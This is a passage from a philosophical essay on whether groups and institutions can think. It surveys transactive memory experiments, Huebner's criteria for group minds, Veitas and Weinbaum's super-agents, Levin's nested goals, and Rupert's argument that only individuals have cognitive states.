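The last column of the table weakens the argument further. The program repeatedly picks a point that clashes with a neighbour and recolours it, at random if no free colour is available. No part of the program thinks, yet its performance also depends heavily on the shape of the network, so this kind of dependence can't by itself be a sign of group cognition. The order of difficulty of the rings was exactly reversed between the program and people, which suggests that the students were doing something cleverer. For example, some deliberately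 created clashes to break a deadlock, and Kearns and colleagues counted 181 moves in which a student created a clash despite having a free colour. But this was the cleverness of individual students. In a later study, *From “In” to “Over”*, people who could see a whole network also solved network problems impressively well alone.

A third experiment, which Ludwig also describes, shows a group developing a division of labour without planning one. A computer chose a number between 51 and 100, and each member of a group submitted a number from 0 to 50, trying to make the total match. After each round they learned how far off they were, or just whether the total was too high or too low. If everyone reacts to "too low" by raising their number, the group overshoots. Over repeated games with 106 participants in 18 groups, some members came to react strongly while others held steady, which improved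 the results. But smaller groups did better than larger ones, and a person working alone would not have had this coordination problem at all.

### Remembering who knows what

Theiner and his co-authors make their best case with memory. In many couples, one partner keeps track of the bills and the other of birthdays, and each knows what to ask the other. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory and compared it to computers that each keep a directory of what is stored on the others. Partners can work out who knows what by agreeing who will deal with what, learning what the other is good at, or noticing who heard a piece of news first.

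Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested this on 59 couples who had dated for at least three months. They kept some couples together and paired the other people with strangers of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences. Each sentence had an underlined item to remember, which belonged to one of seven categories, such as food, history or television. The partners expected to be tested together and weren't allowed to talk. For half the pairs, the experimenters assigned some categories to one person and the rest to the other, and put labels on the table as a reminder. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, each person, working alone, wrote down the items they remembered. An item counted for the pair if either person had written it down.

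| Average items recalled by the pair | Categories not assigned | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.40 | 23.75 |
| Strangers | 27.64 | 30.14 |

When no categories were assigned, couples remembered more than strangers, though the researchers admit that this difference was "not particularly robust". Assigning categories to couples reduced their recall by much more. A person who has to switch to a new way of organising material often remembers less because the old scheme gets in the way, and the same seemed to happen to a pair. The couples already had a scheme of sorts, since they agreed about which of them knew more in an average of 5.5 of the seven categories, against 4.0 for strangers.

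Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) found a similar advantage in working groups. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, either individually or in groups of three. A week later everyone worked in groups of three, and those who had trained together stayed together. These groups remembered more of the procedure and built better radios than groups whose members had trained alone. After studying videotapes, the researchers concluded that training together had helped mainly by creating a transactive memory system. According to Lewis and Herndon (2011), later research in laboratories and workplaces has consistently found that groups with better transactive memory perform better.

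Theiner and his co-authors say that a memory system has to store information from experience, make it available later, and use it to deal better with new situations. A radio team does all three. What each member bothers to learn depends on what the others know, so the team's memory is not just the sum of its members' separate memories.

But each piece of information is still in somebody's head, and so are the directories. In Wegner's experiment the partners neither talked while studying nor helped each other recall, so all their coordination came from what each expected the other to remember. Even if a couple's combined score under assignment resembles that of a single confused memory, Wegner and colleagues explain the poor performance in terms of two people, each of whom sometimes followed the new plan and sometimes slipped back into the old one.

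### Huebner's stricter test

Huebner accepts that groups can have minds, but thinks many of the usual examples don't qualify. He first requires that the intentional stance, Dennett's method of predicting what a thing will do by assuming it is rational, work well for the group's behaviour. He also requires the group to be built in a similar way to a human mind, which on his account consists of many specialised parts, each doing a limited job without access to what the others are doing. This structure must produce flexible, goal-directed behaviour.

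Deborah Tollefsen's review of *Macrocognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out three conditions for this machinery. Different parts of the group must be dedicated to different tasks. The parts, which may be people or people with their equipment, must pass their results to one another so that the results combine into something larger. They must do this in a shared "trading-language", which lets each part use the others' results without knowing how they were produced. The navigation team fits well, since a plotter can use a bearing without knowing how to operate the sight.

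Huebner also gives three reasons for refusing to credit a group with a mind:

- **A few people supply the intelligence.** The organisation exists to carry out their plans, and everyone else is their tool. Wringe, in another review of *Macrocognition*, reports that Huebner excludes the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, partly on the ground that it served the goals of its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer.
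- **The behaviour follows from simple individual rules.** Termites build elaborate nests this way, without any plan of the nest in the colony. The trails between the virtual cities would fail for the same reason.
- **The group does nothing more sophisticated than its members do.** After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, one of the companies that had helped build it, fell much further than those of the others. The journalist James Surowiecki wrote that the stock market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner replies that individual traders made judgements and the market added them up.

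The third rule also excludes List and Pettit's main examples. A panel of three judges may vote on the premises and infer that a defendant is liable, but as Blomberg notes, each judge can make that sort of inference alone. Huebner therefore denies a mind to groups that List and Pettit count as agents, while the navigation team, which doesn't vote, satisfies the rule.

Teams of crime scene investigators also do well on his test. Specialists examine different kinds of evidence, and the team combines their findings into an account of what happened. Huebner also suggests, more tentatively, that large collaborations in particle physics come close to having full minds. They divide the work among many specialists, can make mistakes, and have procedures for catching them. According to Wringe, Huebner thinks particle physics at institutions such as CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, is organised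 in the right way and molecular biology is not.

But Huebner doubts that even these groups have beliefs as people do. He thinks minds come in degrees, and that most group minds are closer to a beehive's than to a person's. A bee's dance indicates where food is and sends other bees there. A person who believes there is food in a field can ignore it, lie about it or wonder who owns the field. Huebner thinks the states of simple group minds are like the dance, tied to the immediate situation and without the structure of language.

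Physics collaborations are well beyond that, but they raise a different problem, because no single member may understand the whole project and the person who writes up the results may not have done the research. If nobody can check the justification for a claim or answer for it, Huebner finds it hard to see "why this should count as knowledge at all". Tollefsen thinks he gives up too soon. She argues that if the collaboration's methods reliably produce true results, the group might know things that none of its members could justify. Researchers could find out whether its methods are that reliable.

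Huebner also has to show that the crossed lines on the chart mean something to the team, and not just to the plotter. He replies that the plotter's understanding isn't self-sufficient either, since it depends on processes in the plotter's brain and on shared standards for drawing and reading charts. Blomberg accepts that the lines both inform the plotter and guide the team. But he thinks they represent the position for the team only in the sense that a bee's dance represents food for a hive. To establish more than that, Huebner would have to show that the team itself responds to the standards that make a plotted position right or wrong.

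### Institutions as parts of people's thinking

Another explanation of the same facts also starts from Otto's notebook but attributes the thinking to people. Petracca and Gallagher (2020), in *Economic cognitive institutions*, define a cognitive institution as one without which some human thinking would not exist or even be possible. Their main example is the market, and the legal system is another.

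A judge who decides that a contract is void, for instance, is doing something that nobody could do in a society without contract law. The rules, the earlier cases and the procedure for hearing both sides are part of how the judge reaches the conclusion. On this view they do more than help, as good lighting does, because there would be no such conclusion without them, although the judge is still the one who reaches it.

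Economics provides some evidence that institutions take over part of people's reasoning. Clark, drawing on the economist Douglass North, argued that traditional economic theory predicts behaviour well where institutions leave little room for choice, even though real people don't reason as it assumes. Competition forces firms to behave as if they were maximising profits, whatever their managers are like. The theory does worse with consumers, whose choices depend more on their own ideas. A firm can therefore look very rational because of the market around it, and anyone who relies on the intentional stance may wrongly credit that rationality to the firm itself.

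Clark later added that something outside the head counts as part of a person's memory only if it is reliably available and easy to consult, and the person normally trusts it without checking. He says other people's opinions usually fail the last condition. By this standard, bearings that the plotter accepts without question could be part of the plotter's thinking. A careful judge checks a witness's testimony, so it could hardly be part of the judge's thinking.

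*Group-Level Cognition* (Wilson, 2001) makes the distinction that this approach needs, between the claim that groups have a psychology and the "social manifestation thesis", which holds that individuals have some psychological abilities only as members of groups. For example, a juror can help to reach a verdict only as part of a jury, but it doesn't follow that the jury has a mind. The philosopher Robert Wilson was responding to the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who had revived the idea of a group mind by arguing that natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. Robert Wilson argues that writers on the subject had confused the two claims.

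These views are less distinct in practice. Frolov (2022), in *Post-Northian institutional economics*, reports that Petracca and Gallagher regard cognitive institutions as "shared mental processes", and that researchers in this tradition now pay more attention to whole systems of people, tools and norms than to individuals. If the process is shared and researchers study the whole system, it is harder to explain why only the people in it are thinking.

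### Could an observation decide between them?

Several of the results that seem to favour group cognition fit both views. A navigation team can do what no member could do alone, but a plotter can also do more with other people's bearings than without them. The shape of a network affects both how well a group performs and what each member has to deal with.

Changing a group's membership looks more promising. If the radio teams' ability belonged to the members separately, it should survive when people who trained together are split up and put in new teams. Liang and colleagues kept those people together, so they didn't test this. A loss of the ability would still be hard to interpret, because people who move also no longer know who in their team is good at what. Giving newcomers that knowledge directly could show how much this matters, and Wegner's experiment came close to doing so. Labels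 showing who should remember which categories raised the strangers' average from 27.64 items to 30.14, not far short of the 31.40 that couples managed unaided. Most of the couples' advantage, then, may come from something that each partner can know individually. This counts against the idea that the pair has a memory beyond what its members know, at least for lists of words.

Huebner, in *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, places relationships on a scale from using other people as tools to collaborating with them. A shopper who relies on the layout of a supermarket is only using it, and Huebner thinks the same is true of people who look things up on the internet. But when a couple piece together their memories of a holiday by talking, each prompting and correcting the other, he thinks they may form a single memory system. He admits that this is hard to prove, because a determined individualist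 can treat everything one partner says as information that the other takes in and thinks about.

It may be more useful to ask who, if anyone, ends up with the result. After a position fix, the plotter knows where the ship is, so the thought can belong to a person. Suppose a machine drew the lines and steered the ship by them, and nobody looked at the chart. The crew and their instruments would still locate the ship and respond to where it was, but no person would have the thought. A particle physics collaboration may be a real example, if its result depends on more expertise than any member has. Someone who believes that only people think could reply that each physicist understands a part and trusts colleagues for the rest, or that the ship's case involves computation but no thought. Both replies are consistent, but the second relies on a view about what thinking is that further observation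 of the crew would not test.

Goldstone and Theiner (2017) would not accept that one has to choose. In *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, they look for the same kinds of process in individuals and in groups, and in their view "smart people can provide the interacting parts for smart groups". Wilson's distinction is compatible with this, since belonging to a group could give people new abilities while the group had abilities of its own. The disagreement is then over whether describing the group as thinking explains anything that a full account of its members, their tools and their connections would leave out. Wringe has doubts, because each group that passes Huebner's test seems to do so through its own peculiar mechanisms, so there may be no general laws of group cognition to discover.

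Blomberg suggests watching how a group deals with outsiders. If another ship radioed that the plotted position was wrong, a team that rechecked its bearings and then corrected or defended the position would be doing more than passing information along. This is close to Pettit's test of whether others can hold a group to what it has said. A company might pass it without having the specialised parts that Huebner requires, and Blomberg sees no reason why such a company couldn't be held responsible.

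## The case from the same organisation at every scale

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *Cognitive Development of the Web*, set a very low standard for group minds, in contrast to Huebner's high one. They define cognition broadly enough to fit a cell, a person or a state, and describe how small cognitive agents combine into larger ones. They conclude that social networks, government agencies and nation states are cognitive agents, because the same kind of organisation recurs at every scale.

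### Cognition as two selections

Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, start with a minimal definition of an agent as something that links events to actions in a regular way. An event is any difference in the surroundings that affects the agent, and an action is any effect the agent has on its surroundings. A cognitive agent also repeatedly selects which events matter and what to do about them. Veitas and Weinbaum call the first selection attention and the second intention.

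The selections must depend partly on the agent's own state at the time. If the latest event alone determines what an agent does next, no cognition is involved. An agent can lack one of the two selections but not both. For example, something that reacts to every event may still select its reaction.

An electron lacks both, because every change in the surrounding field affects it and that change alone determines how it moves. Suppose, by contrast, that a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room has been warming or cooling, so nobody can predict what the thermostat will do from the temperature alone. Veitas and Weinbaum therefore count it as a rudimentary cognitive agent. They exclude an electronic calculator, although it processes far more information, because the sequence of buttons pressed determines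 what it displays.

A government flood agency passes easily. If 40 millimetres of rain fall while its reservoirs are half empty, the duty officer may just make a note of it, but if the same rain falls when they are full, the officer may open the gates and warn people downstream.

Selection also discards information, and agents in different states discard different things. A farmer, an insurer and a flood engineer will each remember something different from the same weather forecast. Veitas and Weinbaum think this is how agents develop their own perspectives. They expect groups to do well because agents with varied perspectives can together cope with more kinds of disturbance than any of them could alone.

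### Coalitions and super-agents

The account of how agents combine adapts a theory of consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars. In his theory, many specialised processes in the brain compete for attention, and the winner's information goes out to all the others. Veitas and Weinbaum replace this single stage with many temporary groupings, which they call coalitions. Suppose the flood agency employs forecasters, engineers who run the pumps and barriers, and local officers who warn residents. A flood would then go like this:

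1. **Joint detection.** Heavy rain upstream, sodden ground and a high tide are each routine. Between them, the staff notice that all three are happening at once. This is a compound event, and its parts need not have a common cause.
2. **Temporary grouping.** The people whose work it affects form a coalition. Those who have dealt with floods together before join more readily, much as connections between brain cells strengthen with use.
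3. **Coordinated action.** They decide together what to do. The engineers close the barrier while the officers clear the lowest streets, and for the time being their effort and equipment belong to the coalition.
4. **Dissolution.** When the water falls, they go back to their other work but remember whom they worked with.
5. **Reinforcement or decay.** Each flood makes the same people more likely to group together next time, especially if they succeeded. Between floods, this tendency sinks back towards its starting level.

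The same engineer may also belong to a coalition that deals with droughts. If two coalitions need someone at once, that person works with the one they have the stronger tie to. A coalition can manage without a few of its members if their abilities overlap enough with those of the others.

The paper gives no figures for reinforcement and decay, but a simple example shows how they work. Suppose the tendency to regroup starts at 1, each flood adds 4, and half of anything above 1 fades every year. With a flood every year, the tendency rises to 5, 7, 8 and 8.5, and levels off near 9. After a single flood, it falls from 5 to 3, 2 and 1.5, and within ten years it is almost back to 1. Veitas and Weinbaum want the tendency to fade because this frees people from coalitions that are no longer useful. If every grouping became permanent, the larger agents built from them would be less varied.

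A coalition that keeps recurring becomes a cognitive agent itself, which Veitas and Weinbaum call a super-agent. Each member takes the others into account, so their states become linked and together form a context that belongs to the whole. In the flood agency, this context might include alert levels, maps and habits of working together. The super-agent also has a kind of memory, since its structure pairs a type of event with a response. Super-agents can also combine into larger ones. The flood agency, the hospitals and the army might form a national emergency service in the same way, and that service might be part of a state. Veitas and Weinbaum trace such a series from cells through organs, bodies, groups and institutions to whole civilisations.

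This account fits volunteers who turn out whenever the river rises better than it fits a public agency. The agency's staff turn out because it is their job, and the government pays them in dry years too. Under the decay rule, twenty years without a flood should dissolve the group, and preventing that is one of the main reasons to set up an agency. The account also doesn't specify how the members join up and coordinate. For List and Pettit, the procedures by which members reach a joint position are what make a group an agent. Here the group needs only a strong enough habit of acting together, so Pettit's beach rescuers could become a super-agent just by rescuing people often.

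### How far instead of whether

Philosophers who ask which creatures think often begin by looking for a feature that separates cognition from processes such as metabolism. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* calls this the "definition-first approach". Veitas and Weinbaum also define cognition, but so broadly that nearly everything qualifies, and they are more interested in what stage an agent's cognition has reached, how it got there and how it might develop. For example, one flood agency might only react to water that has already arrived, while another forecasts floods and changes its methods when a forecast is wrong.

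Veitas and Weinbaum (2018), in *Living Cognitive Society*, connect this development with coordination inside the system. In settled periods the parts work closely together and the system has few options. When old patterns break down, its boundary may shift and it could develop in several directions. A flood agency might go through such a breakdown after its defences failed and its engineers no longer agreed on what defences were for. Veitas and Weinbaum think societies need these breakdowns as much as order, and they criticise governments for trying to keep institutions stable.

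In this theory, worldviews guide the selections. A worldview is an integrated way of making sense of things and acting on them, and a person or a group can have one. It shows in a person's values, a company's by-laws, a city's regulations and a state's laws. When a river rises, an agency whose rules require keeping rivers behind walls would have reason to build the walls higher, while an agency whose rules require giving rivers room would have reason to let some fields flood. In the earlier paper, Veitas and Weinbaum also claim that worldviews come before social institutions and are the reason those institutions exist.

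That is hard to accept for many real institutions. A parliament may pass a flood law with the votes of farmers who want compensation, builders who want contracts and conservationists who want wetlands. The law then fits nobody's worldview, just as the majority judgements in Pettit's example of the three workers fit no worker's opinions. Saying that the law expresses the state's own worldview assumes that a state can have one.

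### Goals that nest from cells to societies

The biologist Michael Levin reaches a similar view from experiments on living tissue. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he defines a self by the goals it can pursue. He uses "goal" in the engineer's sense of a state that a feedback system works to bring about or maintain. When experimenters disturbed tadpoles so that their facial organs were in the wrong places, the eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths and stopped when they had formed a largely normal frog's face. The shape of a face is far too large to be a single cell's goal, so Levin attributes the goal to the cells as a collective.

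Levin compares selves by their "cognitive light cone", the range in space and time over which they can register events and try to influence them. A tick's light cone covers little more than its immediate surroundings. A dog remembers a good deal but won't care about what will happen in the next town in two weeks. People can plan decades ahead and worry about the whole planet. Selves also nest inside one another. The cells, the organs, the animal and the swarm it belongs to each have goals, and these can conflict. In cancer, on Levin's account, cells lose the signals that tie them to their neighbours and go back to pursuing the goals of a single cell.

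Levin thinks the same concepts apply to societies of animals. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) includes corporations in its list of agents and profit in its list of goals, and says the approach could also be applied to economies. But Levin and Resnik count a collection of parts as an agent only if it pursues goals that differ from those of the parts in scale or in kind.

Bodies meet this condition more clearly than institutions do. A flood agency may have a hundred-year plan that will outlast all its staff, just as a body outlasts most of its cells. But an engineer at the agency can understand the plan and want it to succeed, whereas no cell can have a goal about a face. The agency's goal might therefore simply be the goal of the people who wrote the plan. Showing that the goal is the agency's own would require further evidence, such as a case in which its procedures produced a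 goal that none of its staff had.

Economists have drawn parallels with biology too. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) adopts Masahiko Aoki's view of the firm as a distributed computation, in which departments respond to what they know locally and the firm turns market signals into coordinated action. He compares people and firms to genes or cells, and institutions (rules, norms and laws) to the networks that regulate genes. On this view, a firm may be an agent, but contract law is part of what connects agents.

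Harré also uses the Price equation from evolutionary theory to separate competition between groups from competition within them. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people, of whom 80 are careful workers in the first firm and 20 in the second. The first firm doubles in size and the second doesn't grow. Carelessness spreads in both, and the careful share falls from 80 to 75 per cent in the first and from 20 to 15 per cent in the second. The careful share of the combined workforce still rises from 50 to 55 per cent, because the first firm's growth adds ten percentage points and the changes inside the firms take away five. Competition between the firms has had an effect, but neither firm needed a goal for this to happen. Evidence of selection at several levels is therefore not enough to show that there are agents at each of them.

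Boer and Sileno, in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, offer a closer comparison between a state and a single agent. They note that an organisation can look like one agent from outside and like many from inside, and list the functions that either kind of agent needs. In a state, the executive gives directions and carries them out, the legislature makes and publishes rules, and the courts interpret what has happened and declare its legal effect. Much of what Veitas and Weinbaum call attention takes place outside the government. Courts usually rely on people to notice a wrong and bring a case, and the news media have long competed to direct everyone's attention.

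This comparison also suggests that a body that both gives directions and interprets events can go wrong by interpreting events to suit its existing plans. A flood agency would be in that position if it built a barrier and then ruled on whether the barrier had failed.

### Is the definition too easy to meet?

Veitas and Weinbaum's distinction between the thermostat and the calculator is inconsistent. Pressing the equals key gives 12 after "7 + 5" and 35 after "7 × 5", because the calculator has stored the earlier key presses. Since it responds differently to the same latest event, it is cognitive by their test. They exclude it by considering the whole sequence of key presses, but the whole sequence of past temperatures also determines what the thermostat does. Both devices pass if we judge them by the latest event and fail if we judge them by their history.

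Veitas and Weinbaum could find a better reason to treat the thermostat and the calculator differently in other things they say about cognition. The thermostat works towards a set temperature, and its heating changes the temperature that it registers next. The calculator has no such goal, and its display affects its later inputs only if a person reacts to it. But Veitas and Weinbaum also say that cognitive activity includes learning from success and failure, and an ordinary thermostat never learns. Requiring learning would rule out their simplest example, but it would make their claim about institutions more interesting, because some agencies learn from their failures and others repeat them.

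As it stands, the definition is so broad that states easily qualify as cognitive agents. If a thermostat is one, the flood agency very likely is too. But meeting the definition doesn't show that the agency has beliefs, can reason or deserves blame. Veitas and Weinbaum's list of cognitive agents includes bacteria, anthills and technological artefacts. It also includes worldviews, so they also count the outlook that guides an agent's selections as an agent.

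An even stranger case in their later paper is Agatha Christie, who wrote detective novels under her own name and six romances as Mary Westmacott. Veitas and Weinbaum treat Christie and Westmacott as two social identities with the same status as a corporation or Wikipedia, and they hold that such identities operate as cognitive agents. But one woman thought up all the books, so counting two agents here amounts to counting roles, and the same could be true of counting institutions as agents.

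Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, object to attributing goals this freely within biology, warning that attributing them to "anything and everything" is at least as counterproductive as refusing to attribute them at all. Their test is to imagine moving something elsewhere in its normal environment. If it can keep itself going and reproduce there, it is a candidate for having goals. Most organisms pass, and so do beehives, which beekeepers routinely move. A heart fails, because it works only when connected to the rest of the body in the right way. It can still be useful to say that the heart is for pumping blood, but any goal belongs to the animal.

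Bourrat and Barron don't apply their test to human institutions. If we did, the flood agency would be classed with the heart, because it would soon stop working without the treasury that funds it and the laws that let it close roads. Its goals would therefore belong to the state. A company that funds itself through sales would do better, though it needs courts and customers, and few companies reproduce in any obvious sense. The test may be too strict for institutions, but it separates cases that the two selections group together.

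Neither of Veitas and Weinbaum's papers studies an actual institution. The first gives no case of an agency or a state forming, acting or learning. The second mentions Wikipedia, the group of mathematicians who published as Nicolas Bourbaki, and the clash between Edward Snowden and the US National Security Agency, but only as brief illustrations. The papers show that one can describe institutions in the same terms as cells and thermostats, but not that doing so would teach anyone something new about an institution.

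### Could degrees supply what the definition lacks?

The best reply is that calling something cognitive was never supposed to be informative, and that the interesting question is how much it can do. Levin and Resnik make this reply more convincing than Veitas and Weinbaum do. They too count a home thermostat as an agent, though not a lump of granite, because an agent must at least persist towards a goal and be able to reach it from different starting points. Beyond that they list more than twenty further capacities, including learning, planning, language and morality. They also insist that observation can't settle which of these a system has. Researchers have to interfere with it and see how it responds. An emergency exercise could do this for a flood agency:

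| Capacity | Ordinary thermostat | Flood agency | Possible test of the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persisting despite difficulties | Yes, while the heating works | Probably | Prolong the exercise until the first shift has to hand over |
| Reaching the goal by other means | No | Probably | Declare the main barrier out of order |
| Learning from experience | No | Varies | Repeat last year's exercise and compare the mistakes |
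| Planning ahead | No | Varies | Forecast a flood a week away and see what staff prepare |

An agency could fail any of these tests, so we would learn something from the results that we can't learn from the bare definition. The results would also be useful in practice. Levin and Resnik argue that a system's capacities determine how best to influence it: a clock needs a mechanic, a dog can be trained, and a person may respond to reasons. If an agency learns from its mistakes, publishing a report on its last failure may be enough to improve it; otherwise, someone will have to rewrite its rules.

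But the results wouldn't add up to a single level of development. An agency may plan a century ahead and still repeat last year's mistakes, and Levin says that the range of possible selves doesn't form a simple line. Veitas and Weinbaum do place one system on a scale, comparing human society at its present stage to an infant that has reflexes and impulses but no distinct wishes. They don't measure anything to support this comparison, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

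Unlike a thermostat, a flood agency is made up of people who can already learn, plan and speak, so it would score higher than any dog even if its organisation contributed nothing. To find out what the organisation contributes, one could run the same exercise with two similar groups of staff, one following the agency's usual procedures and the other improvising. If both did equally well, the capacities would seem to belong to the staff. If only the first group coped when the barrier failed, the procedures would have contributed to its success, although an individualist could still say that they only helped people to think.

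## The case that only people think and act

Procedures can make a flood agency's staff more effective without giving the agency a mind. As a test for group minds, Rupert proposes in *Against Group Cognitive States* that a group's mental states, if it has any, must help to cause something. If the thoughts and actions of individuals already account for everything the group does, we have no reason to suppose that the group has thoughts too.

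Rupert asks only about cognitive states, the ones that produce intelligent behaviour. He leaves out consciousness because he thinks groups so clearly lack it that relying on its absence would make his case too easy.

### Hiring Sally

Suppose someone explains Microsoft's hiring by saying that the company intends to develop a new operating system. Rupert considers one new employee, Sally, who has an offer letter, a key to an office on the Microsoft campus, and money arriving in her bank account from an account in the company's name. These things happened because members of a committee voted to hire her, people in human resources exchanged messages, and someone sent the letter. Every step is something a person thought, said or did, with the help of paper and computers. Rupert concludes that an intention held by Microsoft itself would add nothing to the explanation.

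Rupert can still accept that the sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" is true. Around the time of the 2000 census, it was roughly true that the average American family had 3.14 members, though no single family had that number. Facts about many families made that sentence true, and facts about many employees could make the sentence about Microsoft true. Rupert therefore doesn't have to explain, as a fictionalist does, why false sentences are so useful.

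He treats apparently intelligent group behaviour in the same way. If 80 per cent of the food in an area is at one site and 20 per cent at another, many kinds of animal split between the sites in about those proportions, as if the group had worked out how to eat efficiently. But a single great tit also divides its visits according to how much food it has found at each site. If 100 great tits each make 80 per cent of their visits to the richer site, about 80 of them will be there at any time, though no bird is trying to produce that split.

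A hiring committee may be following a policy whose authors have since left and whose purpose nobody remembers. Rupert replies that individuals still had to write the policy, and others had to read it and decide to follow it.

That seems right for any single event, since nothing happens at Microsoft unless a person or a machine does it. But an account of how Sally got her job does not explain why Microsoft would have hired another programmer if she had turned it down, or if different people had sat on the committee. An intention held by the company would explain both. Rupert replies that such patterns are just combinations of what individuals think and do, so they give us no reason to recognise a new kind of thing.

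### The objection from neurons

Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis object that this reasoning would eliminate individual minds too. When Sally signs her contract, her hand's movement can presumably be explained completely in terms of her neurons. If a group has no intentions because its behavior can be explained completely in terms of its members, then Sally should have none either. Since she obviously has intentions, they argue, something must be wrong with the argument.

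Part of Rupert's reply is that we have independent evidence of individual minds. Each of us can tell that we have thoughts. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own motives, but someone who is wrong about why she took a job has no reason to doubt that she thinks. We also predict one another successfully by attributing beliefs and desires. So Rupert rejects group mental states only if they explain nothing that individuals' mental states don't already explain and there is no other evidence for them.

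Successful prediction doesn't favour individuals as clearly as Rupert needs it to, because Tollefsen's argument for group agents begins with equally successful predictions about companies. Rupert could say that these predictions work only because of what the employees think, but his opponents could answer that predictions about a person work only because of what that person's neurons do.

He therefore relies more on a distinction between removing duplicates within psychology and removing psychology altogether. If the committee members' intentions explain Sally's hiring, an intention of Microsoft's is a duplicate, and we can drop it and still have a psychological explanation. If we replaced Sally's own intention with neurons, we would give up psychological explanation and lose something by doing so. People whose brains are in different states can all intend to accept a job, and neuroscience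 might be able to describe what they have in common only as a long list of dissimilar states.

This distinction answers the objection as Goldstone and Gureckis put it, because we can refuse to count an extra thinker without denying that there are any thinkers. But it doesn't show that Microsoft's intention is a duplicate. A company can hire programmers by a committee vote, by one manager's decision or with software that ranks the applicants, and the staff may believe in the project or care only about their pay. A description of what these cases have in common, in terms of individuals, could also turn out to be a long list of dissimilar states, even though all of them would be psychological.

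Rupert discusses a comparison with mass that makes redundancy seem even less important. The mass of a rigid body is the sum of the masses of its parts, and perhaps it has no effects beyond theirs. Physicists still accept that the body has a mass, because their theory implies it. Rupert considers whether groups might likewise have cognitive states, simply because they have the structure that our best theory of cognition requires, and answers that they lack that structure. For example, someone may warn the police by flipping a light switch, and flip the switch by reaching for it. This chain of actions ends with a motor routine, a fairly independent process that moves the arm. When a company acts, the chain usually ends with a whole person, who has a decision-making system as well as motor routines. Rupert allows that an automated factory might be an exception.

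Rupert's case therefore depends on groups being built differently from thinkers, as well as on what groups do being explainable in terms of individuals. Huebner argues that parts of a person's mind can carry the same content as the person's own thoughts, so Rupert's reasoning would make the person's thoughts redundant. Rupert accepts this if those thoughts are meant to be something beyond the parts, because he holds that a person's thinking just is the activity of the mechanisms inside that person. But someone who believes in group minds can likewise say that a company's thinking just is the organised activity of its staff and equipment.

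### Does simplicity favour individuals?

Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, use an identification of this kind against Rupert. They suppose that there are two complete explanations of how Microsoft developed an operating system. The first covers what employees thought, how they communicated, what equipment they used and what rules coordinated them. The second includes all of this and also attributes beliefs and intentions to teams and to the company. Sprevak and Statham argue that the first explanation is no simpler than the second on any of three measures, even though it leaves out the extra beliefs and intentions.

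One measure of an explanation's simplicity is how many kinds of thing it requires. By this measure, attributing further beliefs and intentions to a company adds no new kind of thing, because explanations in terms of individuals already include beliefs and intentions. If the company's states were of a completely different kind, it would be a mistake to call them a mind.

Another measure is how many things of each kind a theory posits. David Lewis thought this number didn't matter, but Daniel Nolan argues that it does. His example is beta decay, in which atomic nuclei lost more energy than physicists could account for. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unknown particle, the neutrino, carried off the rest. A million neutrinos, each with a millionth of the energy, would have fitted the data equally well, but Nolan thinks it was rational to prefer one.

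Sprevak and Statham argue that the group explanation does no worse even if Nolan is right. The individual explanation already has to describe how Microsoft is organised, and the group explanation adds no structure because it identifies this organisation with the structure of a mind. They also argue that it doesn't increase the number of beliefs. Someone who believes that her house has six rooms would also agree that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight, and so on without end. If all of these count as beliefs, each employee has infinitely many, and adding the company's won't make the total any larger.

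The last measure is elegance, which they take to mean using few undefined terms or being short. Any new terms for the company's states would have to be defined, so they wouldn't add to the number of undefined terms. The group explanation may also be shorter. Suppose an employee finds some information on a company hard drive, understands it and passes it on to colleagues, who act on it. The individual explanation has to include each step, whereas the group explanation can simply be that the company retrieved the information from its long-term memory.

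The argument about infinite beliefs proves too much, because it would also let us credit the lifts in Microsoft's offices with beliefs about which floor they are on. That would add no new kind of thing and wouldn't increase the total number of beliefs. The argument also doesn't answer Rupert's objection that the extra states would explain nothing. Pauli had missing energy to account for, but Rupert thinks Sally's hiring is already fully explained without the extra states. A shorter explanation does have some benefit, though perhaps only convenience.

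A better reply is to identify the company's mind with its organisation. This adds no extra cause, so there is nothing to remove for the sake of simplicity. It also leaves open whether that organisation is a mind. Sprevak and Statham don't claim that it is, and they accept that a group might be too unlike a person to have a mind.

### A different species of mind?

Human thinking has many peculiarities that no company is likely to share. According to one theory, when someone reaches for a cup, the brain uses a copy of its command to the arm to predict where the hand will land, and corrects the movement if necessary. It would seem prejudiced to say that nothing can think unless it works like this. Some defenders of group minds therefore say that companies and people have different kinds of mind, much as bats and whales are different kinds of mammal.

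Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, asks what would make group minds and individual minds two species of one kind, rather than two different things that share a name, as the two minerals called "jade" do.

Rupert applies this question to an argument made by Christian List. Social scientists' best theories of how firms behave in markets treat firms as having beliefs and desires, and List thinks we should provisionally accept that things are as our best theories describe them. Rupert replies that the states these theories describe may be real and important without being the kind of state that people have. List and Pettit are functionalists, so they define a belief by its role in a network of states, and in people that network includes hope, fear, perception, memory and dreaming. A firm choosing its most profitable product may resemble a person managing the household budget, but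 that is a small part of what goes on in either. People also do things that groups don't, such as posting dating profiles and changing their babies' nappies.

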